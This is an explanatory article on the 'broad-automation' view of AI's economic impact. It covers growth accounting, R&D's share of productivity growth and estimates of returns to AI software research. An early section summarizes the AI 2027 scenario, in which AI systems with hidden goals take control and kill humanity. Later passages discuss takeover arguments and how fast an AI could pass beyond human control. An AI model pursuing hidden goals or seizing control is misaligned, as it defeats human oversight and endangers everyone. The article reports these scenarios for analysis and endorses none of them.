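# AI and economy-wide automation without a research-driven takeover

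## What the broad-automation view claims

Proponents of the broad-automation view expect most of the economic value of artificial intelligence (AI), and most of its effect on growth, to come from automating ordinary work such as office tasks, manufacturing, maintenance and resource extraction. They expect automated scientific research to play a minor role. The view took shape at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In 2025 the view's main authors, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents.

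The best-known version of the rival story, which starts inside an AI laboratory, is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains AI agents that write code better than its own engineers and uses them for AI research. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, and during 2027 they surpass humans in every field, before AI has taken over most ordinary jobs. In one of the scenario's two endings, the systems have hidden goals, take control and kill humanity. In the other, the developers slow down and keep control, and a small committee ends up with authority over the most powerful technology in the world.

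Many people who expect AI to matter most through research are not thinking of a takeover. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett name heads of AI companies as their opponents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways in which AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of curing all diseases and "solving" energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he also expects AI's effect on science to surpass all its other effects.

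### The authors and their texts

The earliest of the main texts, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), reviews three economic arguments for a great acceleration of growth and nine against it. Erdil and Besiroglu judged that none of the nine decisively ruled it out. The essay on broad automation followed in March 2025, along with a long podcast conversation between Erdil and Barnett about how soon the change would come.

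Erdil and Barnett's essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, whose issues express their authors' opinions, not the institute's. The views on Epoch's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, are also the speakers' own, and the institute presents them as its researchers' "candid takes". In another newsletter issue, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) says that many others at Epoch expected AI to take over remote work much sooner than he did.

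On April 17, nine days before that issue came out, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary labor, not from Amodei's "geniuses in a data center", and estimated the market at about $60 trillion a year, the world's total wage bill. Dyos (2025) described the reaction in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, and some readers asked whether its research had been contributing to AI development all along. The three now had a financial stake in the claim that most of the value lies in ordinary work. That is a reason to check their figures but a weak reason to dismiss their argument, because the 2023 review predates the company. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) disagreed with several of their beliefs, especially that human-level AI is relatively far off,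 but granted that founding the company was a natural step for people who held them.

The remaining works from 2025 are three essays on the company's site. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 30), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) set out the firm's starting point. In *The future of AI is already written* (October 6), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that the full automation of work is inevitable and desirable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 25), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

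In August 2026, Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, relayed a Business Insider report that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. In September, the Chinese news portal 新浪网, in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relayed Business Insider's report that Google had completed its hiring deal with Mechanize and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind from August. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a newsletter issue from February, opens by arguing that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a fundamentally flawed way to forecast when AI can do a person's work.

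### Five claims

The view bundles together five claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. Research yields a minor share of AI's economic value.
2. AI takes over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do the whole of a researcher's job.
3. AI research cannot speed itself up very far on a fixed stock of chips.
4. Economic growth may become explosive all the same.
5. The change spreads across the whole economy, and everyone can see it coming.

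In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they deny that research would be the best use of AI. They estimate that formal research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. Even once AI can do all of a researcher's work, they expect it to speed up science mainly by doing the work that supports research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

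In this argument, "value" can mean either the benefit to society or the revenue that determines where companies put their machines. These can differ because a laboratory that makes a discovery captures only part of what it is worth to everyone. Barnett argues in the podcast that even if researchers created enormous benefits that nobody pays them for, an AI company would have little reason to devote most of its computing power to research. This supports a prediction about deployment, but doesn't establish how much good the research would do if someone did pay for it.

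The claim about the order of automation concerns a researcher's whole job. Scientists handle samples, run equipment, coordinate with other people and keep projects on course for months, and Erdil and Barnett think a system that can do all of this could already do most other jobs. An AI system that writes nearly all of a laboratory's code therefore does not refute them if people still do the rest. This also makes the claim less reassuring than it seems. Someone who expects a research-driven leap can accept that a researcher's last tasks will be automated late and still think that automating the other tasks will greatly speed up research.

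The third claim is that what AI forecasters call a software-only singularity is unlikely. This is a hypothetical loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, which lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again. Erdil and Barnett think the loop would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort, but they think it also needs experiments, which require chips. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will be ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles. He calls his arguments here "not very strong".

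Proponents of the broad-automation view write that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable activities, and they expect growth to speed up greatly when it does. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier level, which excludes mere recovery from a disaster. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before the end of this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that number. In their account, this growth would come from the economy as a whole, as AI systems produce output and owners reinvest part of it in more chips, machines and factories, which produce more output.

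In their essay on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett describe the change AI will bring as "diffuse" and "salient". It is diffuse because automation happens across a large part of the economy, not mainly in research occupations, and salient because it displaces workers on a scale that most people notice. They expect several disruptive waves of automation, over years or decades, before AI brings explosive growth or great advances in medicine. They call this process a "general automation explosion" rather than an "intelligence explosion".

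In their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett and colleagues also reject a sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to resist control and a time when it could destroy humanity. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which cannot take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, and that it will last long enough for people to observe problems and correct them. This argument depends on the earlier claims, because a fast loop inside one laboratory could carry a system through the middle range in months.

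The claim about fixed hardware is therefore more important than its place in the list suggests. If it is false, a laboratory could go from partly automated research to systems that can do any job before most firms had adopted the previous generation, and the claims about order and visibility would probably be false too. The other claims depend less on one another. Research jobs could be automated first while nearly all revenue still came from ordinary work. AI could also spread visibly and gradually through every occupation without causing explosive growth, for instance because regulation held growth back.

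### Where the three agree and where they differ

In the podcast, Erdil and Barnett describe a "standard Epochean view", which they both hold, that the main impact of AI will come from using it to do the cognitive and physical tasks that people already do for pay. They also agree that people are impressed by higher mathematics because few can do it, but that the economy depends on skills nearly everyone has, such as carrying out a plan and changing it when circumstances change. All three authors signed the founding statement of Mechanize, which lists much the same skills as weaknesses of the AI models of early 2025.

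Erdil and Barnett differ on dates. Asked when growth in American or world output would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row, Erdil said about 35 years from 2025, and Barnett said 10 to 15. Barnett said he was about as far from Erdil as from Amodei. Even given cheap AI as good as people at everything, he saw only a 70 to 80 percent chance of growth above 30 percent a year. Erdil's estimate for the automation of all remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer, fell from about 30 years in the podcast to about 20 years, or roughly 2045, in the newsletter a month later.

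A long timeline is thus Erdil's own position, not part of the authors' shared view. Fast AI progress since 2025 counts against his dates, but it counts against the five claims only if research is also pulling ahead of the rest of the economy or AI is improving quickly without more hardware. The October 2025 argument that society should speed up full automation is also separate from the five claims. It rests on a judgment about what is good for people, and someone who accepts all five claims could still want to automate slowly.

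### Growth accounting and elasticities

Much of the dispute turns on a few tools from economics. Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the contributions of its inputs. In the usual version output depends on capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labor, and the rule is:

growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labor

Here α is the weight of capital. Suppose α is 0.4, capital grows by 4 percent a year, labor by 1 percent, and output by 3.2 percent. Capital contributes 1.6 percentage points of growth and labor 0.6. The remaining 1.0 is growth in total factor productivity, the part that neither more capital nor more labor explains. Output per worker grows by 2.2 percent, of which 1.2 points come from capital deepening, the growth of capital per worker.

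Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that capital and labor don't account for. It reflects new technology from laboratories, but also better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods between firms. Crediting all of it to research gives a much larger estimate of the value of research than Erdil and Barnett's.

The weights in the rule are output elasticities. An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. For labor in the United States it is around 0.6. If it stayed at 0.6, doubling the labor force by adding AI workers would raise output by about 52 percent. In a competitive market, an input's elasticity roughly equals its share of total income. The broad-automation view bases its rule of thumb on this: the most valuable thing to automate is whatever the economy currently pays most for.

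AI could multiply some inputs a thousandfold, and an output elasticity measured on small changes may not hold for such a large one. Whether it holds depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At s = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At s = 1, the output elasticities stay constant whatever the mix of inputs. When s is below 1, a scarce input limits output no matter how much there is of the other.

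The standard formula for two inputs X and Z, both set to 1 at the start, is:

output = (a × X^r + (1 − a) × Z^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

The weight a is the output elasticity of X at the starting point. Now hold X fixed and let Z grow without end. If s is below 1, then r is negative and the term with Z shrinks toward zero. What remains is a ceiling: output can rise at most by a factor of a^(s/(s − 1)). With a = 0.5 and s = 0.7, the exponent is −7/3 and the ceiling is about 5. The same formula gives these multiples of starting output for other values of s, with a still at 0.5:

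| Increase in Z, with X fixed | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Without limit | 5.0 | 512 | No ceiling |

The three columns are still close together at a tenfold increase, but the ceilings differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A slightly wrong estimate of s from ordinary economic data, in which inputs change slowly, can therefore give a badly wrong answer about the extreme case. Erdil and Barnett take their example of 0.7 from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing. They know of no good estimate for AI research, where X would be computing power for experiments and Z the effort of automated researchers.

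The formula also applies to the growth that Erdil and Besiroglu hope for. Here X stands for the tasks that only people can do, and Z for everything that machines have taken over. They credit Philippe Aghion and colleagues with showing how human tasks can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete, which economists call a Baumol effect. If the human tasks have a weight of 0.1 and s is 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold. At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would take almost nine years to reach that limit.

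## How much of economic growth comes from research and development

In an Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett argue that research will yield a minor share of AI's value, starting from the past growth of the American economy. They use averages for 1988 to 2022 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over that period, labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Total factor productivity grew by about 0.8 percent a year, of which research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points.

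For government-funded research, Erdil and Barnett rely on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which attributes about a quarter of total factor productivity growth to such research, or another 0.2 points. Private and public research together contributed 0.4 points, which is half of total factor productivity growth but only about 20 percent of labor productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute around half of labor productivity growth to capital deepening, and much of the remainder to sources such as better management and the spread of knowledge.

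### Checking the 20 percent

The figures for private research match those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2024), which covers private businesses outside farming. Labor productivity in these businesses grew by 2.0 percent a year between 1987 and 2022. More capital per hour of work contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.3, and total factor productivity 0.8, including 0.2 from research. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which extends the period to 2024, total factor productivity growth is 0.9 percent a year and research still contributes 0.2 points.

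That 0.2 points includes only the spillovers from private research and leaves out the direct return. If a drug company develops a treatment and a competitor studies it and makes a better one, the first company's earnings from its drug are the direct return on its research, and the help it gave its competitor is a spillover. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), the bureau leaves out the direct return because it already counts the labor and capital used in research among the economy's inputs, and the value of those inputs roughly equals the direct return. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D)*, its data page for these figures, the bureau advises users to include both effects.

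The official accounts count the direct returns to research as a contribution of capital, because statisticians treat past research as an asset of whoever paid for it. The index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve's public database, FRED, implies that this asset added about 0.12 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth between 1987 and 2022. Including this raises the contribution of research to about 0.52 percentage points, or 27 percent of that growth.

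Erdil and Barnett support their estimate with US spending figures. Americans spend about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and about $1 trillion on private research, and capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private research did. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies decide how much research to do based on what they expect to earn from it, while the 0.2 points attributed to private research are by definition the part that benefits other companies.

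The 0.2 also rests on an assumption. The bureau adds up past spending on research, subtracts depreciation to get a stock of research, and then calculates:

contribution to growth = rate of return × yearly increase in the research stock ÷ last year's output

It uses a 30 percent rate of return on private research, taken from many studies of firms, industries and individual research projects. If the true spillover return were 60 percent, the contribution of private research would be twice as large.

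Estimates for public research differ more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018) assumes a return of only 10 percent on public research and estimates that it contributed 0.05 points a year to growth from 1987 to 2016, a quarter of the figure Erdil and Barnett use. The bureau's economists had little evidence when they chose the rate. One broad study had found that public research had about as high a return as private research, but they lowered that estimate because much public research has no commercial aim.

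Fieldhouse and Mertens had better evidence. They examined every major postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies and picked out those that other economic events were unlikely to explain. They tracked productivity for 15 years after each change. When new nondefense funding raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent, total factor productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. They subtracted an estimate of the part of this gain that came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that expanded at the same time. They found no clear effect of defense research in either direction and counted its contribution as zero.

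By November 2024, Fieldhouse and Mertens had lowered their estimate of government research's share of postwar productivity growth from a quarter to a fifth. Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.2 points a year still holds, since the December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper puts the contribution at 0.19 points a year for both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021. The result depends on the space race, and is only marginally statistically significant without the years around 1960. Replacing the 0.2 points with the bureau's 0.05 and leaving out direct returns would lower the share of labor productivity growth explained by research to about 13 percent. The evidence is therefore consistent with a range of roughly 13 to 27 percent, provided capital deepening is counted separately from research.

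### Capital that follows research

Much capital deepening is a consequence of productivity growth. In the Solow growth model, the standard textbook account of long-run growth, people save a constant share of output and invest it. Suppose research raises total factor productivity by 0.4 percent. Output rises by 0.4 percent, investment rises with it, and in time the capital stock is also 0.4 percent larger. Since capital has a weight of about 0.4, this adds another 0.16 percent to output, which brings more investment, and so on:

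0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.67

By this estimate, research accounts for 0.67 of the 1.9 percentage points of labor productivity growth, or 35 percent. Including direct returns raises the share to just under half.

The model predicts labor productivity growth of 1.8 percent for the period, close to what the Bureau of Labor Statistics measured. It adds the contributions of total factor productivity (0.8 points) and workers' skills (0.3 points) and divides the sum by 0.6. In their 2012 note, the bureau's economists acknowledged that when technical progress makes better capital possible, growth accounting assigns the whole gain to investment. Computers, communications gear and other information equipment supplied 0.3 of the 0.9 points from capital, and it is hard to imagine businesses buying so much of it without decades of research on chips.

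The correction makes sense for AI because the question is what would happen if there were more research, and more capital would follow. A skeptic could fairly object that research can't take all the credit for capital that people had to save for, but how the credit is divided doesn't change the effect of more research.

### Labor against research

Erdil and Barnett's second argument compares output elasticities. They put the elasticity for labor at about 0.6 and think it is probably around five times the elasticity for research, which would put research at about 0.12. The growth figures are consistent with this. In the bureau's data for the total economy, the combined stock of private and public research grew by about 3.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2016, so a contribution of 0.4 points implies an elasticity of 0.11, and a contribution of 0.52 points implies 0.14.

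Erdil and Barnett also consider a higher elasticity of about 0.3. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research effort it takes to keep productivity growing. Its parameters imply the 0.3 figure if research is the only source of total factor productivity growth, an assumption that Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. A study described in the bureau's 2012 note also supports a value of about 0.3. Using data from 16 advanced countries between 1980 and 1998, the economists Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie estimated elasticities, excluding direct returns, of 0.13 for business research and 0.17 for public research, which add up to 0.30.

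Doubling an input multiplies output by 2 raised to the power of the input's elasticity. The last column of the table uses each elasticity divided by 0.6, to account for the additional capital that accumulates in the Solow model when output rises.

| Input doubled | Elasticity | Rise in output | Rise once capital has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labor | 0.6 | 52% | 100% |
| Research, at a fifth of labor's elasticity | 0.12 | 9% | 15% |
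| Research, at the value implied by Bloom and colleagues | 0.3 | 23% | 41% |

Correcting for capital therefore adds less to the estimated importance of research than it seemed to. The correction raises the share of past growth attributable to research, but investment also rises when labor increases, and the gap between the two elasticities stays the same. Doubling all labor raises output more than doubling all research at either value.

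### The return on an extra dollar

Doubling all labor also takes far more workers than doubling research labor. Erdil and Barnett say the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on labor for formal research. Adding 1 percent to all labor therefore costs 20 times as much as adding 1 percent to research labor, but raises output only five times as much. An extra dollar spent on research labor would thus raise output about four times as much as an extra dollar spent on labor in general. If the elasticity for research were 0.3, it would raise output ten times as much.

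This conclusion follows arithmetically from their figures, but they do not draw it themselves. The calculation attributes the whole effect of research spending to researchers. If half the effect comes from laboratories and equipment, the factor of four falls to two.

The calculation weakens the rule of thumb that the most valuable thing to automate is whatever the economy pays most for. An AI system that could do either research or ordinary work would, at first, add more to output by doing research. Most of the value could still come from ordinary work, because the return on research falls as research expands. If the elasticities stay constant and workers can move freely between research and ordinary work, output is highest when the economy divides labor between the two in proportion to their elasticities. A sixth of all labor would then do research if the research elasticity is 0.12, and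 a third if it is 0.3. Today the share is about a twentieth. This implies that the economy has too few researchers now, but that most AI labor would still be best used for ordinary work.

Nor does the calculation show what AI companies will do, since they would capture only part of the extra output from research.

### If AI multiplies research effort

An input's contribution to past growth depends on both its elasticity and how fast it grew. Research effort has grown by a few percent a year, and AI could multiply it within a few years. One reader of Erdil and Barnett's essay argued that this makes the historical record a poor guide. Every past figure comes from an economy with limits that AI could remove. Few people have the ability to be scientists, raising and educating one takes more than two decades, and a scientist can do only several hours of hard thinking a day.

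The same elasticities give a rough idea of what would follow. Take 20 units of ordinary labor and one unit of research labor, as in Erdil and Barnett's spending ratio, and put all new AI workers into one or the other. Output becomes the following multiple of today's, before any response from capital:

| AI labor added, compared with today's ordinary labor | All in ordinary work | All in research, at 0.12 | All in research, at 0.3 |
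|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| As much | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Ten times as much | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

At both 0.12 and 0.3, research is the better use of AI labor while that labor is scarce. Ordinary work becomes the better use once AI labor reaches about three-quarters of today's ordinary labor at 0.12, but only at about 18 times today's labor at 0.3. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for a time when AI workers are abundant than for the years when the first capable ones appear, yet they expect the main effect to come from non-research work "at every moment in time".

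Two things weaken the case for research in those early years. The gains arrive late, 8 to 15 years after the funding in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, although faster researchers might shorten the wait. Research also needs laboratories, materials and trials, and AI workers alone cannot increase the supply of these. If such inputs kept research from growing more than fivefold, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the 4.9 in the table would fall to 1.6. Ordinary workers need machines and buildings too, so the 4.2 is also too high if the workforce grows suddenly. But the economy already produces machines and buildings in bulk, and a larger workforce could produce more.

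Bloom and colleagues give another reason not to expect a lasting boom from a single surge in research. They found that research effort rises steeply while each researcher contributes less and less. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In a passage quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*, they estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often just to keep growth constant.

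A one-time increase in the number of researchers therefore raises the level of output but does not permanently raise its growth rate. At an elasticity of 0.3, ten times as much research would about double output, and doubling it again would take a hundred times as much research as today. The elasticities in the table already include this decline, so it does not reduce them further. Research can keep accelerating growth only if the supply of researchers also keeps growing quickly. AI research may be special because its results can supply more AI researchers.

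### How large the spillovers are

Some economists think research is worth far more than the official figures suggest. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, tried to count all its spillovers at once in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022). They concluded that the benefits to society are many times the costs, even on conservative assumptions. They estimated that American research, private and public, returns 67 percent a year. One of their more cautious calculations multiplies the benefits by 0.4, which still leaves benefits of 5.3 times the costs and a return of 27 percent a year, according to a 2020 Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title about their work.

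Research can have a high return and still account for a small share of growth, because the country spends much less on it than on other investment. Jones and Summers's figure cannot show that the share is large, because they compare the value of the whole economy's growth with the cost of innovation, which assumes that innovation produced the growth. Erdil and Barnett dispute that assumption, crediting management, learning and the spread of knowledge with much of the growth.

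More direct evidence comes from a study of American firms that Fieldhouse and Mertens cite. The study used changes in tax incentives to measure the effects of additional research by firms, and estimated that private research returns 55 percent a year to society. Fieldhouse and Mertens get a similar figure for private research, 56 percent, by subtracting the part due to public research from Jones and Summers's total. Both figures include what the investing firm earns, while the bureau's 30 percent does not, so the estimates of spillovers differ by less than these percentages do. The figures suggest that the bureau may undercount spillovers from private research, but probably not by a factor of several.

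Suppose the spillover return is nonetheless 60 percent. Private spillovers would then contribute 0.4 percentage points a year, direct returns 0.12 and public research 0.2. Including the capital that follows, research would account for about 60 percent of labor productivity growth. But spillovers from private and public research would also have to explain 0.6 of the 0.8 points of total factor productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett find it hard to believe that research explains most of that growth, because total factor productivity varies so much between countries and periods for other reasons.

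This objection is stronger for differences between countries than for growth at the technological frontier. A poor country can raise its productivity for decades by adopting methods developed elsewhere. The most advanced economies also gain when lagging firms catch up with leading ones, but those gains would shrink if nobody found new methods. Some of the growth that growth accountants credit to the spread of knowledge therefore depends on earlier research. Nobody knows how much, which is the main reason to treat 20 percent as a low estimate rather than a measurement.

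### Cures, longer lives and what counts as research

These are all shares of measured output, which hardly reflects some of the most valuable results of research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites the work of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, as an example of research that does not show up in measures of growth. Marginal Revolution similarly argues that health innovations can be extremely valuable without raising gross domestic product.

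When Barnett linked to the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2025, readers there and on a second forum raised this objection. One asked whether an end to aging and disease would not be worth more to him personally than anything broad automation could offer. Another wrote that the value of a cure for cancer would far exceed its effect on the economy. This reader added that the essay treated the heads of AI companies as part of a debate they were not having, since they had predicted that AI would do enormous good without trying to divide that good between research and other work.

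A third reader, who recommended the essay, questioned the importance of the growth figures rather than their accuracy. In this reader's view, even if broad automation adds more to output, automated research on AI, chips and weapons might add more to a country's power, and rivalry between states could push governments to prioritize that research.

Barnett answered that the essay's thesis does not imply that technological progress matters less than other sources of value. He wrote that formal research is only one part of what sustains progress, since people also need infrastructure, tools and supporting labor to run experiments and bring the results into wide use. He restated the thesis in terms of elasticities, saying that automating research alone would raise output significantly less than automating labor outside research.

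The answer makes the claim precise and much narrower. If AI systems build a laboratory, manufacture a new drug and deliver it to patients, that work counts as broad automation, even if the drug depended on a discovery. A reader could accept Barnett's version and still agree with Amodei or Hassabis that new medicine and technology will be the best things AI brings.

The restated claim is also still about output. A drug that gives retired people ten more healthy years might be worth more to them than decades of ordinary growth, yet add almost nothing to output per hour worked. The case for using AI to develop such a drug does not depend on whether research produced 20 percent or 60 percent of past growth.

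## Whether automated AI research can accelerate itself

A software-only singularity, which Erdil and Barnett consider unlikely, could begin at a company whose AI system can do all the work of its research staff. Many copies of the system run on the company's chips and find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, without anyone having to build a factory or power plant, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

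The first automated researchers would already form a large workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

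Progress would probably speed up when automated researchers started work, but it might not keep accelerating. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson separate these two questions in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. After the initial jump, the growing automated workforce would push progress forward while the remaining improvements became harder to find. Eth and Davidson think the workforce's growth would probably outweigh the added difficulty, so progress would keep accelerating.

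### The condition for acceleration

Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Anson Ho describe this race with a standard model of innovation in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Let A be software efficiency, the amount of research work a system does per unit of computing power, and let I be research input:

growth rate of A = k × I^p × A^(−b)

Here k is a constant. The exponent p measures how much more research speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the research input, so I is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(p − b). Growth speeds up only if p is larger than b.

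The table shows one case of each kind, both starting with a doubling of efficiency in 12 months.

| Time needed for | p = 0.6, b = 0.4 | p = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 48 months |

In the first case, the doublings come so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite in less than eight years. In the second, progress continues but keeps slowing. Economists call the ratio p/b the returns to research effort and write it as r. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles, and it equals 1.5 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

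No real system becomes infinitely efficient. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) adds that the model leaves out how long each round of the loop takes. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if that time shrinks toward zero, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Even with three-month rounds, progress could be very fast. If each round made software ten times as efficient, it would be ten thousand times as efficient after a year. Ord's argument makes a literal singularity less likely, but it doesn't rule out enough progress in one year to overwhelm everyone outside the laboratory.

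### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its playing strength. They converted these gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and compared them with the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold but too uncertain to rule out a value above it. Each test uses computing time, so the estimate does not isolate the contribution of researchers' thinking.

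They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each field they had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing. Their median estimates of r were all above 1, but none significantly. Bloom and colleagues had found an r of only about 0.32 for the American economy, so software research seems unusually favorable to a feedback loop. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett use these estimates to give such a loop even odds if research effort is the only input.

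Later estimates have not settled the matter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026), Tadepalli compares his own figure with earlier ones, including those by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought) and by Ho and Parker Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

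| Estimate by | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below 1. Small differences in r matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

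Some of these estimates probably overstate how much researchers contributed. Tadepalli, for example, divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in laboratory staff. But laboratories were also expanding their computing power quickly during those years. If some of the progress came from that, extra researchers alone would achieve less than his figure implies.

### Experiments as a second input

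Erdil and Barnett think much of AI's software progress comes from computing power, because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments. They note that software progress and experimental compute have both grown faster in AI than in other fields of software, each by three- to fourfold a year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report one estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

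The matching growth rates are suggestive, but both could reflect growing investment in AI. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the match can't show how far one input can replace the other. They also point out that software libraries and coding assistants have already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic acceleration. But people still did the rest of the work, so this doesn't show what would happen if AI did all of it.

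Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same elasticity applies between experimental compute and researchers, and the two have equal weights, research on a fixed stock of chips can't exceed about five times today's pace, however many AI researchers there are.

Erdil and Barnett write that at 0.7 the loop would fizzle out before software efficiency improved tenfold. The ceiling alone doesn't imply this, because it limits the pace of research rather than the total result. If efficiency now triples every year and ideas did not get harder to find, five times the pace would multiply efficiency by 243 in a single year.

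They do get harder to find, and including this makes the claim plausible. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers at first raises research input by only about 40 percent, because the chips for experiments have not doubled. The loop then speeds up only if r is above 2, rather than 1. At an elasticity of 0.7 and an r of 3, progress would accelerate until efficiency had risen about fivefold and then slow down, though efficiency could keep improving. For the acceleration to last through a tenfold gain, r would have to be about 3.7, well above every central value in the table.

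The same reasoning applies when the elasticity is 1. Nothing caps the pace of research in that case, but with equal weights r still has to stay above 2 for research to keep accelerating. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to AI researchers by about two-thirds, to below 1. Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9 also comes from Ho and Whitfill, but without this correction.

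A remark by a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team supports a weight of that size. In Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, he guesses that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". This implies a weight of about 0.7, though it is one person's guess about one program.

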